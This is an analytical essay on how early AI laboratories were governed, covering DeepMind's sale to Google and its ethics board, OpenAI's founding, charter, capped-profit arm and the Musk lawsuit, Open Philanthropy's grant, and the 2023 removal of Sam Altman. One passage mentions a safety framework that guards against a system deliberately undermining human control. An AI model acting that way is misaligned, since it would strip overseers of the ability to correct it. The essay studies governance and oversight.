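A promise in a sale contract is useful only if someone can enforce it. After the sale, Google was DeepMind's sole shareholder and the founders were Google's employees. To enforce the agreement, the founders would have had to sue their employer through a company it owned. The former investors had been paid, with a return of 5,000 per cent for the early ones, and had no obvious reason to sue over ethics. The public had no standing to sue and did not learn that the contract existed until 2019.

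The founders' remaining leverage was that they could resign and take their best researchers with them. This would have hurt Google, but it would also have defeated their purpose, because Google might have kept the technology and lost the people who wanted to restrain its use. The founders also had a financial reason to stay. Hodson puts the value of Hassabis's shares at about £100 million and cites a source who said Alphabet delayed by two years the date at which the founders could leave with their full payment. Hodson doubts that money influenced Hassabis much, but someone responsible for restraining a company should not have to wait for that company to release his fortune.

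The agreement gave the board control over core AGI technology, but that technology did not yet exist, and there is no agreed test for when a system becomes AGI. Meanwhile, Google could merge teams, set deadlines and sell products, and each decision made DeepMind more dependent on Google. By the time anyone could plausibly say that AGI had arrived, DeepMind might no longer be the separate company that the board was supposed to protect.

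Conflicts of interest made the board less likely to use even the powers it had. The founders were supposed to help oversee their own work. Google's executives had a duty to its shareholders. Musk, who hosted the first meeting, had invested in DeepMind and was soon backing a competitor. Without such people, the board might have lacked expertise in AI as well as power. But none of them had both independence and a clear reason to stop a profitable project.

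Finally, Google came to have more to lose by keeping its promise. In 2014 DeepMind was a research company whose programs played video games, and Google gave up little by agreeing to share control over a future technology. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) recounts that Google declared a "code red" in late 2022, after ChatGPT came out, because it feared for its search business. DeepMind's researchers were now essential to defending search, Google's main source of income.

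The founders had every reason to foresee this. They believed that AGI would be the most important technology in history, so they should have expected its owner to want control most just when their board mattered, which was a reason not to rely on that owner's promise. In their defence, they did see the problem, or they would not have hired barristers and then spent years negotiating Project Mario. Their mistake was to complete the sale before settling who could enforce its terms. Afterwards Google could wait, and the founders had to persuade it to give back something it already owned.

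### Hassabis's case for a seat at the table

Hassabis drew a different lesson. In Mallaby's account, he came to think that safety depends more on trust among the people in charge, and on having a say in their decisions, than on governance structures.

There is a reasonable argument for relying on a trusted executive instead of a charter or board. No charter can anticipate every decision about a technology that changes from month to month, and a board that meets a few times a year will know less than the person running the lab. An executive whom the owner trusts can object before a project has money and a deadline, and can choose which issues to press, but could do neither after resigning. Asked whether the world can trust Hassabis, Mallaby said he was very confident that Hassabis's values were good.

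Good values are useful only if the person who holds them has influence and keeps it. Hassabis was leading Google DeepMind when Google dropped its weapons pledge in 2025, and he co-signed the company's explanation. He may have agreed with the change, or he may have accepted it to preserve his influence for something he thought more important. Outsiders cannot tell which. This is a weakness of relying on private influence, because almost any concession can look necessary to keep it.

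The Pentagon contract shows how little influence employees below the leadership had. More than 580 Google employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter urging Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reconsider. Alex Turner, who had spent over two years on DeepMind's safety team, resigned in June 2026 after months of internal advocacy that he said had gone nowhere. He had tried to win the support of Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. In London, DeepMind staff launched a bid to form a union, which *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) describes as potentially the first at a frontier laboratory. Google declined to recognise it voluntarily and offered talks through Britain's conciliation service. These employees had concluded that they could not rely on trust alone and needed a formal structure with some bargaining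 power.

In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. He said he wanted time to focus on the big picture and to influence what was coming, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the unit's chief technology officer, took over its daily operations and reports to Pichai. Pichai wrote to staff that they had to accelerate their work.

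Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the change moved power from London to Google's Californian headquarters and cost the lab some of its independence. One called it a small step in a continuing trend. A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy and that Hassabis's role had expanded. He may have more influence over long-term strategy as Alphabet's chief scientist, but he no longer makes the day-to-day decisions about which models the lab trains or when it releases them. The trust he built with Google's leaders does not automatically pass to his successor, whereas a written rule would have.

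Google did do safety work during these years. In its 2025 statement, it reported more than 300 research papers on responsibility and safety and described its Frontier Safety Framework, a set of procedures for testing advanced models and guarding against dangerous capabilities. One risk the framework addresses is that a system might deliberately undermine human control. The founders hoped for this kind of benefit, and Google might have done less of this work without Hassabis and Legg. But the framework is Google's own policy, so it does not resolve the question of enforcement.

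Hassabis no longer seems to think that having a say in one company's decisions is enough. He said in April 2026 that DeepMind was "only one actor in this now", alongside five or six other leaders and the Chinese laboratories. In July he called for a new American watchdog, funded by the industry and answerable to the US government. It would screen the most advanced models and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

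The proposal is consistent with Hassabis's scepticism about company boards. A board can restrain only its own company, and its owner will always have a reason to overrule it while competitors keep advancing. A regulator that binds every company removes that reason. Hassabis had told Axios in February 2025 that rules for AI work only when most nations agree to them, and that such agreement was getting harder to reach. But if safety needs a regulator of this kind, the original plan for one careful laboratory to build AGI first and handle it well could not have worked for long after rivals appeared.

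### Would refusing to sell have gone better?

An independent DeepMind would have kept control of its technology, at least at first. With less money and computing power, it would probably have developed AI more slowly. Google would also have lacked the team that built AlphaGo, which beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016, a decade earlier than experts had predicted. Musk might have had less reason to back a rival, since he wanted a counterweight to Google in particular. Refusing to sell therefore looks better to someone who wanted more time.

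The case for selling is that if DeepMind had stayed independent and short of funds, Google and Facebook could have recruited its researchers one by one, with no oversight agreement. Google already had Google Brain and enough money to hire almost anyone. Hassabis would have kept control of a company that no longer led the field, so in the inequality k would have been high and s close to zero.

Independence might also only have postponed the problem. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, in part to avoid the pressures of a company like Google, and took $1 billion from Microsoft within four years. An independent DeepMind would have needed similar sums to stay at the frontier, and its games business would have had to be extremely successful to provide them. Its founders might have ended up negotiating with a large technology company in 2019 instead of 2014, with more achievements to bargain with but also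 more competitors and higher costs.

Selling to Facebook would almost certainly have been worse for oversight, since Facebook rejected the board outright. The case against the founders is that they could have demanded stricter terms from Google. In January 2014 they had two bidders and, on Hodson's account, no urgent need for cash. They could have insisted that an outside trust hold a share with the power to veto certain uses, or that the rights to their technology go to an independent body if Google broke its word. Google might have refused, but then they would have learned how serious its promise was while they still owned the company, and could have decided whether to stay independent and accept slower progress.

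Refusing to sell would have been hard for the founders, because their plan required them to be in front. It makes most sense for a laboratory willing to fall behind, and such a laboratory could not also promise to be the one that developed AGI, and to do it carefully. The sale probably brought AI forward by joining a very strong research team to one of the richest companies in the world, though nobody can say by how many months. In return, the founders got some influence over Google's research and a board that never gained the power to overrule the company.

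## OpenAI: founding a rival to offset Google

In May 2015, sixteen months after Google bought DeepMind, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk to suggest a rival. Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", named after the American programme that built the atomic bomb, in which a nonprofit would hold the technology on the world's behalf. Musk replied two hours later that the idea was probably worth a conversation.

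The emails became public after Musk sued Altman and OpenAI. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation on LessWrong, gathers them from court documents and OpenAI's own posts. They are an incomplete record of the founders' thinking. One commenter suspected that powerful people save such discussions for the phone. Another replied that Altman and Musk had both read *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of AI smarter than humans, and had both met Bostrom in 2015.

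### What the founders assumed

Altman's first email consists almost entirely of the replacement premise. He asked whether anyone could stop AI, but a new laboratory mainly affects when AI arrives, and can bring it years earlier even if it is inevitable.

Altman gave more detail a month later, in an email that Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* reproduces from the court documents. He proposed that the laboratory build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", because he thought a future in which many people had AI was the safest. Safety would be "a first-class requirement". Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar of eBay and Dustin Moskovitz of Facebook would decide how to use the technology when it was not obvious what would be good for the world. The researchers' financial rewards would not depend on what they built. Musk agreed to all of it. In November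 Altman added that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

The founders had therefore thought about care and control, but they wrote down much less about why Google would do worse. DeepMind's founders shared their fear of AGI and had negotiated an ethics board, although Musk was unimpressed by its meeting at SpaceX. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and blamed its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two other OpenAI founders, told him in 2017 that they too worried that Demis Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship. They objected mainly to who would hold the power. If the greater danger was that nobody would be able to control AGI, replacing Hassabis would help only if his replacement was better at making it safe. The published emails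 contain no argument that DeepMind was bad at this.

They also contain no estimate from 2015 of how much a new laboratory would speed up research or how Google would respond to one. Google began responding before the launch. On 11 December 2015, a few hours before OpenAI's announcement, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had agreed to join. He suggested raising their pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year, and Brockman later recorded that the founding team got an extra $100,000 each the day after the launch. Two months later, Musk told Brockman to offer candidates even more. The bidding war was an early sign that Google would change its behavior in response to OpenAI, though competing for the same researchers does not by itself make AI arrive sooner.

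Altman promised in May that the project would "aggressively support" regulation. In June, however, he advised holding back a public letter on the subject until the laboratory was under way, because he expected more people to support the letter then. The delay may have been good tactics, but it meant starting a competitor before trying to get rules that would bind every laboratory.

### The objection to open AI

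When OpenAI launched, Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that anything it developed would be available to everyone. Six days later the blogger Scott Alexander published a long reply, *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), on Slate Star Codex.

Alexander imagined a race between Dr. Good, who will test an AI until he is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral has the advantage because testing takes time. The best hope is that the best researchers join Dr. Good and give him enough of a lead to finish testing. If Dr. Good publishes his work as he goes, Dr. Amoral can download it and skip the testing, so the most careless person with enough computers determines how fast everyone else must work.

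He accepted that openness could stop one company from gaining too much power, but he thought this benefit was large only if AI improved slowly and was easy to control. He feared a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from far below human ability to far above it in weeks. That would leave little time for many people to get their own AIs, or to check that a system that was safe when weak would stay safe when strong. If AI improved slowly, governments could break up a monopoly and competitors could catch up, as they had with Microsoft.

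The disagreement depends on how bad a monopoly would be. Let a be the chance that AI improves suddenly and is hard to control. Suppose openness causes a harm of 100 in that case, and otherwise brings a benefit of b by preventing a monopoly. Openness is worthwhile if (1 − a) × b is greater than a × 100. If b is 1, because a monopoly mostly means that rich people have nicer things, a has to be below 1 per cent. If b is 50, because a monopoly could become a permanent dictatorship, a only has to be below one in three. The numbers are invented, but they show why people who feared a dictatorship could read Alexander's essay and still publish. Alexander's partial answer was that a company could overpower a government only if its AI improved too fast for the government to react, and in that case publishing the research would help would-be dictators too.

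Other writers disputed the essay. Hibbard's *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) called for public opinion to turn against secret, large-scale AI projects and stressed how much computing the first human-level AI would need. Krakovna's *Clopen AI* (2016) reported disagreement within the AI safety community and said that many people were right to fear concentrated power. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016) distinguished between kinds of openness. According to O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2016), Bostrom thought that openness about safety measures and goals was plausibly good, while openness about code and science could make the race so close that no one could win it while taking precautions.

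Hibbard's point about computing proved important because frontier AI came to need enormous amounts of it. A careless individual could not build a dangerous system just by downloading a paper, but published research was also most useful to whoever had the most computers, which in 2016 was Google.

### What the founders said in private

On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the court documents sent Musk Alexander's essay and warned him that OpenAI's approach might increase the risk to the world. Musk forwarded the email to his co-founders. Sutskever largely accepted the argument. He wrote that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI, that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still right for the time being "for recruitment purposes",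 and Musk replied "Yup".

OpenAI (2024) published this exchange in its post *OpenAI and Elon Musk* to show that Musk had never expected the company to give AGI away. The exchange does show that, but it also shows that within a month of promising openness to everyone, the founders privately regarded openness as temporary and partly as a way to hire people. They did not hide this for long. In March 2016 Brockman drafted a reply to a fact checker at *Wired* explaining that OpenAI might not immediately share a dangerous technology, and in 2018 OpenAI announced that it expected to publish less.

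Sutskever had answered Alexander's worry about sharing with careless people, but not his worry about speed, which another critic put more directly. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, an early critique on LessWrong, argued that a credible competitor made DeepMind more dangerous than it would have been without an arms race. By sharing its results, OpenAI also made it easier for others to become competitors, and some of them might care less about safety than DeepMind did.

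Eliezer Yudkowsky later went much further, saying that the launch had wrecked humanity's chances of survival. Alexander's essay is some evidence against blaming OpenAI so heavily. People in the field had told him that competition was already intensifying in 2015, with several teams moving faster than anyone had expected. He thought OpenAI looked like "an act of desperation" by people who saw no other way to keep up. If so, OpenAI joined a race that had already begun, though it could still have made that race faster.

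### Paying for a place at the frontier

OpenAI's founders had expected talent to matter more than computing power. Sutskever wrote in February 2016 that powerful ideas came from top people and that large computer clusters were less important. By June 2017 he had changed his mind. Researchers had learned to run one experiment across hundreds of chips, and he estimated that the smallest cluster a laboratory needed to compete had grown 10 to 100 times larger.

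In July he said OpenAI needed to produce the best AI results each year, go from 600 GPUs (the chips used to train AI) to 5,000 as soon as possible, and "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". He thought the hardware for AGI would ultimately cost less than $10 billion. OpenAI had been founded so that Google would not be alone at the front of AI research, but it now planned to get ahead of Google.

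By publishing its work, OpenAI also slightly sped up DeepMind, the Google laboratory it was supposed to offset. Eight days later Sutskever reported, alongside OpenAI's own successes, that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's published algorithms to train simulated figures to run and jump over obstacles. The algorithm probably made little difference to when AGI would arrive, and DeepMind might have found a substitute.

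The next day Musk sent his colleagues a news article about China's ambitions in AI. He said the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work, and that this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed, and wrote that OpenAI should remain a nonprofit until the end of 2017 and then become a for-profit company that also made hardware. He added a government project as a later stage but gave no date for it.

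### The dispute over control

The founders now had to decide who would control the company. Musk wanted to own a majority of the shares and be chief executive. He said he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly. He planned for the board to grow to perhaps sixteen people, which would leave him with about 25 per cent of the influence.

Sutskever and Brockman nearly accepted Musk's terms, but on 20 September 2017 they sent him and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts" raising their concerns. They told Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want that, but he had shown in the negotiations how important control was to him, and they feared he would not give it up when the time came. They wrote that OpenAI existed to prevent an AGI dictatorship, so it should not create a structure that would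 let one of its founders become a dictator.

Musk had told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, because the company would matter much more than any individual once it was on track to build AGI. DeepMind's founders were relying on a threat to leave Google at about this time, but it did not win them independence.

Sutskever and Brockman were almost as wary of Altman. They could not understand why he wanted so much to be chief executive, said that his stated reasons had changed, and asked whether AGI was his main motivation. They also admitted that they had not objected to Musk's terms earlier because they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. Critics of safety-minded founders usually have to guess at such motives, but Sutskever and Brockman described their own, though in the email in which they turned the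 deal down.

Musk replied within ten minutes that he had had enough. He told his cofounders either to leave or to continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding it until they committed to staying. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. The founders had refused to give one man control, but they had not solved the funding problem that had led them to consider it.

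### Tesla, and "if everyone dies"

The founders next considered selling digital tokens to the public. Altman reported in January 2018 that OpenAI's safety staff had many concerns about the idea, and Musk rejected it as a threat to the laboratory's credibility. On 31 January, after seeing a chart in which Google dominated submissions to a leading AI conference, Musk told the others that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". The only ways forward he could see were a major expansion of OpenAI, a major expansion of Tesla's AI work, or perhaps both.

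Brockman answered that night. He called the moral high ground OpenAI's biggest tool and said they should try their best to remain a nonprofit to keep it. He also said they should put more effort into safety, because "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and make clear that they would not destroy the world in a close race to the finish. In the same email he proposed custom chips, a massive data centre, and growth from about 40 staff at the start of 2017 to 900 at the end of 2020.

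He could combine so much caution with so much expansion because he also believed that OpenAI alone was on course to solve safety "at least in broad strokes" within three years. If he had been right, growing quickly would have been much less dangerous. By 2021, OpenAI had grown, but nobody had solved safety.

A few hours after Brockman's email, Musk forwarded one from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla. Karpathy thought OpenAI could not raise enough money to compete with Google. He warned that if it kept publishing anyway, it might be making things worse by helping Google "for free", since Google could copy any advance and apply it at a larger scale. A for-profit company could attract investors, but they might push it in the wrong directions. He suggested that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla and fund itself with the income from self-driving cars. Musk called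 this exactly right, though he thought that even with Tesla's money OpenAI had only a small chance of becoming a counterweight to Google.

Karpathy, an insider, had described a weakness in the founding plan. An open laboratory with little money would help Google, and a rich one would have to answer to its funders. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that OpenAI's staff did not want to work at Tesla. Musk left the board in February 2018, saying he would build a competitor to Google inside Tesla, and in 2023 he founded another AI company, xAI. OpenAI, which was meant to offset Google, had helped to produce both of these efforts.

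### The promise to stop competing and assist

Two months after Musk left, OpenAI published a charter in which it promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. OpenAI said it was concerned that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. It would settle the details case by case, but would typically act when the other project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding in the next two years.

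This was a sensible attempt to deal with racing. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a team without enmity has no reason to cut corners. A team that made such a promise, and whose rivals believed it, would behave like that team.

The promise was hard to rely on, though, because OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival shared its values and was close enough to AGI, and no outsider could make it act. In 2018 the obvious candidate was DeepMind, whose leader OpenAI's founders had described months earlier as a possible dictator. A rival they trusted less would not have qualified, so the promise did not apply to the races most likely to be dangerous. The charter also committed OpenAI to staying "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because it believed policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough. Until someone came close to AGI, only this second commitment affected OpenAI's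 daily work.

OpenAI went on citing the promise as a safeguard, for example in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out a new list of principles without it. Altman wrote that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) reported the change as the end of OpenAI's commitment to step aside. The new wording is broader in one respect, since it includes governments and problems other than a race. But it sets no trigger for this cooperation, and OpenAI no longer promises to stop competing with anyone.

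Altman's reason for building AGI had changed less. Euronews quotes him comparing AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people "do crazy things". His solution was to share the technology so widely that nobody has the ring, which is close to what he had told Musk in 2015.

### The for-profit arm

OpenAI created its for-profit company, OpenAI LP, in March 2019. In a draft of the announcement that Altman sent to Musk, the company said that it would need many billions of dollars and had been unable to raise that much as a nonprofit. It had considered becoming an ordinary company but feared giving up its mission.

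As a compromise, OpenAI capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their money, or $1 billion on a $10 million investment, and any excess would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board would control the company, and only a minority of board members could own a stake in it. Those members could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

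These were stronger protections than DeepMind had from Google, because the nonprofit had legal control and could enforce its wishes without suing an owner. But the company would depend on investors and on the owners of large computers. OpenAI had been renting computing from Google, and Altman was arranging to move to Microsoft, which became an investor later in 2019. In 2016 Musk had insisted on a deal with Microsoft that either side could end at any time, but a laboratory that needed billions of dollars a year could not stay that independent of its backers.

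The nonprofit also lost some of its control. Its board dismissed Altman in 2023 and took him back within days, and OpenAI later restructured so that the board no longer had sole control of the for-profit business. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, notes that the word "safely" had disappeared from the company's stated mission. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, traces the deletion to the 2024 version, which cut the mission to a single sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Wording is weak evidence of what a company does, and in 2026 Altman still listed safe systems and alignment research among OpenAI's needs. The loss of control is more serious, because in 2019 the founders had given the nonprofit's control as the reason that investors would not come first.

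### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk argued in court that OpenAI had broken its founding promise. He had given $38 million in its early years, and he accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He wanted Altman off the board and the for-profit structure undone. He also wanted $150 billion in damages paid to a charitable trust, according to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

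In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said that a jury must decide whether Altman had promised Musk that OpenAI would not become a for-profit company, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won’t Shake Musk’s Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026). On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late, so they did not decide whether Altman had made the promise. The verdict was advisory, but the judge said substantial evidence supported it, adopted it and dismissed the claims.

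The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports that Musk said he would appeal because the result set a precedent for looting charities. He also insisted that Altman and Brockman had plainly stolen a charity and that the only question was when. The verdict neither supports that claim nor clears them, because it did not decide the merits. Even a ruling on the merits would have settled only what they owed Musk and the nonprofit, not whether OpenAI had made AI safer or more dangerous, which doesn't depend on whether a company keeps its promises to donors.

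### The defence that only large capital would do

OpenAI's lawyers told the court that it had to restructure to compete in an expensive race against Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). The figures support that argument. OpenAI says the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, or roughly $135 million, compared with the $1 billion Musk had wanted to announce. Karpathy put DeepMind's 2016 operating expenses at about $250 million, excluding computing, so OpenAI's total donations would have covered about six months of them.

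Musk's own emails also support the defence. In December 2018 he gave OpenAI a zero per cent chance of being relevant to DeepMind and Google without dramatic change, and told its leaders they needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". In 2017 Brockman and Sutskever had hoped that donations might reach hundreds of millions, but Musk thought even that would be too little. He was very probably right, and it is hard to see how OpenAI could have stayed at the frontier as a pure nonprofit.

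This defence shows that OpenAI needed the money to carry out its plan, but not that the plan was still worth carrying out. The founders had wanted a laboratory that was open, free of investors and able to match Google. By 2018 they knew that they could not have all three, and they kept the ability to match Google. They could instead have turned OpenAI into, for example, a smaller institute that studied safety and pressed for regulation. They would have lost most of their influence over how companies built frontier models, and some of their best researchers would have left for Google. The founders needed to weigh those losses against the harm of speeding up the race, but the emails about money are almost entirely about how to catch up.

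### Can a counterweight avoid speeding up its target?

OpenAI achieved part of what Altman proposed in 2015. Google does not have advanced AI to itself, and Hassabis now describes DeepMind as only one of several actors. Someone who most feared a single company controlling AGI can count this as a success, although Facebook and others were also spending heavily, so Google might have faced rivals anyway.

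OpenAI also provoked Google into speeding up. After ChatGPT, Google declared a "code red" and merged its two laboratories. A company already moving as fast as it could would have had no use for such measures, so Google must have been able to go faster, and OpenAI gave it a reason to. In the earlier inequality, r, the risk added by provoking rivals, was therefore above zero, and the founders do not seem to have estimated it.

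It is hard to design a rival laboratory that would have avoided this. If the rival shares its research, the leader can use it. If it keeps its work secret, it needs its own funding, and when OpenAI turned to investors and products for money, it ended up threatening Google's main business. A believable promise to stand aside might remove the leader's reason to hurry, but OpenAI would have struggled to make one to Google, because its founders had started it to keep Google from building AGI first.

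A counterweight can therefore limit a leader's power without speeding the leader up if the leader is already moving as fast as it can, or if the counterweight's influence does not depend on being close behind. Regulators, customers and the leader's own staff have this second kind of influence. Altman offered to support regulation in his first email, but he and Musk put the laboratory first, so Google had a new competitor years before it faced any AI regulation.

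## Funding a laboratory in order to influence it

Some people who feared AGI funded other people's laboratories instead of starting their own. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, invested more than $100 million in over 100 start-ups, hoping to steer AI towards safety. In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023), he says he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care".

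The funder's argument starts from the replacement premise, that the laboratory will exist with or without the funder's money. If so, giving the money does little harm, and the funder may gain early information, a voice in discussions or a seat on the board. Support from someone well known for worrying about AI also improves the laboratory's reputation, which makes researchers who share that worry more willing to join and other donors more willing to give. In return, the funder hopes to be heard when the laboratory makes a decisive choice, such as whether to release a model that might be dangerous.

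Funding a laboratory to influence a later decision works only if the funder or a representative still has a say when the decision is made, knows what the laboratory is doing, has enough votes, and can enforce the result. If each of these conditions independently has a 60 per cent chance of being met, the chance that all four are met is only about 13 per cent.

A laboratory that desperately needs money will listen to whoever provides it, but the money also speeds up its research. But a laboratory with plenty of willing investors would do the same research anyway, and has little reason to listen to any one funder. Safety-motivated funding also replaces money from less careful investors only if the laboratory turns that money away, and it may well accept both.

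### DeepMind's first investors

DeepMind was close to desperate for money early on, and most of its early funding came from Peter Thiel. Jaan Tallinn invested in two later rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. Semafor reports that he also sat on its board. Elon Musk invested too, and told CNBC in 2014 that he wanted to keep an eye on AI rather than make a return. Thiel's reasons are less clear, and he may mainly have wanted a profit.

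Hassabis had few other investors to turn to, so this money probably did more to keep DeepMind going than the later grants and investments did for OpenAI or Anthropic. But the investors lost their shareholder rights when Google bought the company, and Tallinn's 1 per cent stake was too small to block the sale. Musk kept some access through Google's promised oversight board, but he soon backed a competitor instead.

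### Open Philanthropy's seat at OpenAI

Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. In March 2017 it recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, in three yearly payments of $10 million. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership", although it also expected the money itself to do some good.

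OpenAI originally asked Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed general support, which OpenAI could spend on anything. At the time, most of OpenAI's work was on advancing the state of the art.

Open Philanthropy had a serious argument for the grant. It thought reducing AI risk would matter most if transformative AI came within about 20 years, and that OpenAI would then probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on risk. It also distrusted plans for events ten or more years away, and preferred to be close enough to OpenAI to react to whatever happened. That preference makes sense if the closeness lasts, but the grant lasted three years.

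The two organisations already had other close ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this. Such ties help funders learn what is happening in a laboratory, but also make it harder for them to conclude that their friends should not be running it.

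The blogger Benjamin Hoffman objected within weeks in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017). He argued that if the money didn't matter much to OpenAI, it must be getting something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's endorsement. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, so anyone who relied on Open Philanthropy's judgment could conclude that OpenAI was the most important safety project in the world.

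Moskovitz later defended the grant. He saw effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without it. He was right, because OpenAI was already more than a year old. He thought that with less money OpenAI would most likely have created its for-profit company sooner, or its other donors would have given more. He also hoped that taking part had slowed AI down. He said that Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging OpenAI's other leaders to think about them. He was unsure what more he could legally share.

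The $30 million grant, if OpenAI received all of it, made up more than a fifth of all the donations that the nonprofit says it received. It could have paid for experiments OpenAI would otherwise have skipped, though Moskovitz is probably right that a laboratory with such prominent founders could have found the money elsewhere. But his defence also weakens the case for the grant, because a funder that the laboratory can do without cannot get much by threatening to leave. According to Moskovitz, Altman's attitude to the offer was roughly that he would love to have Open Philanthropy involved, and no worries if not. In 2019, before the grant's three years were up, Microsoft invested $1 billion, a hundred times each yearly payment.

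Karnofsky's vote on OpenAI's board gave him more influence than the money did, because OpenAI could not outweigh it by raising money elsewhere. According to OpenAI, he was one of four directors in early 2018, alongside Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. He was still on the board a year later when OpenAI designed its capped-profit company, and he may deserve some credit for its protections, but outsiders cannot tell how much. He left in 2021, after Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board the same year.

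### The board dismisses Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors (Toner, Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley) removed Sam Altman as chief executive. On paper, they had the power a safety-minded funder would want, because they were a majority of the board and legally controlled the company through the nonprofit.

The directors lacked information. Toner testified in 2026 that she had found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board not being very informed (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed, and that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

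In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, Sutskever testified that he had considered proposing Altman's dismissal for at least a year, but waited until departures left a board majority who were not obviously friendly with Altman. He wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and sent it to the three independent directors as a disappearing email. He didn't send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

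Altman returned within five days, after employees protested (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). Nearly all the staff had threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Sutskever, who had expected employees not to feel strongly either way, signed the letter calling for Altman's return. He testified that he signed it to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

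During the crisis, executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman stayed away, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that it would be consistent with the mission. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but thought the answer that week was "definitely" no. Toner's position follows from the charter's logic, because a nonprofit that exists to make AGI safe has no duty to keep a dangerous company running. But letting OpenAI collapse might have achieved little, since its researchers could have continued their work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority.

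The directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy about the idea and that the others were much more supportive, Toner most of all. According to Marketing AI Institute, Toner has denied arranging the call with Anthropic and denied that the others supported a merger. The talks ended almost immediately. A merger would have removed one competitor from the race, but it would have needed the cooperation of the same employees.

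Sutskever partly blames the failure on the directors' inexperience, and he called the process rushed. Much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, and he did not check it with the other people it named. Better-prepared directors might have gathered stronger evidence and won over senior staff before acting, but they would have had to do so without Altman noticing, in a company where he controlled most of what they heard.

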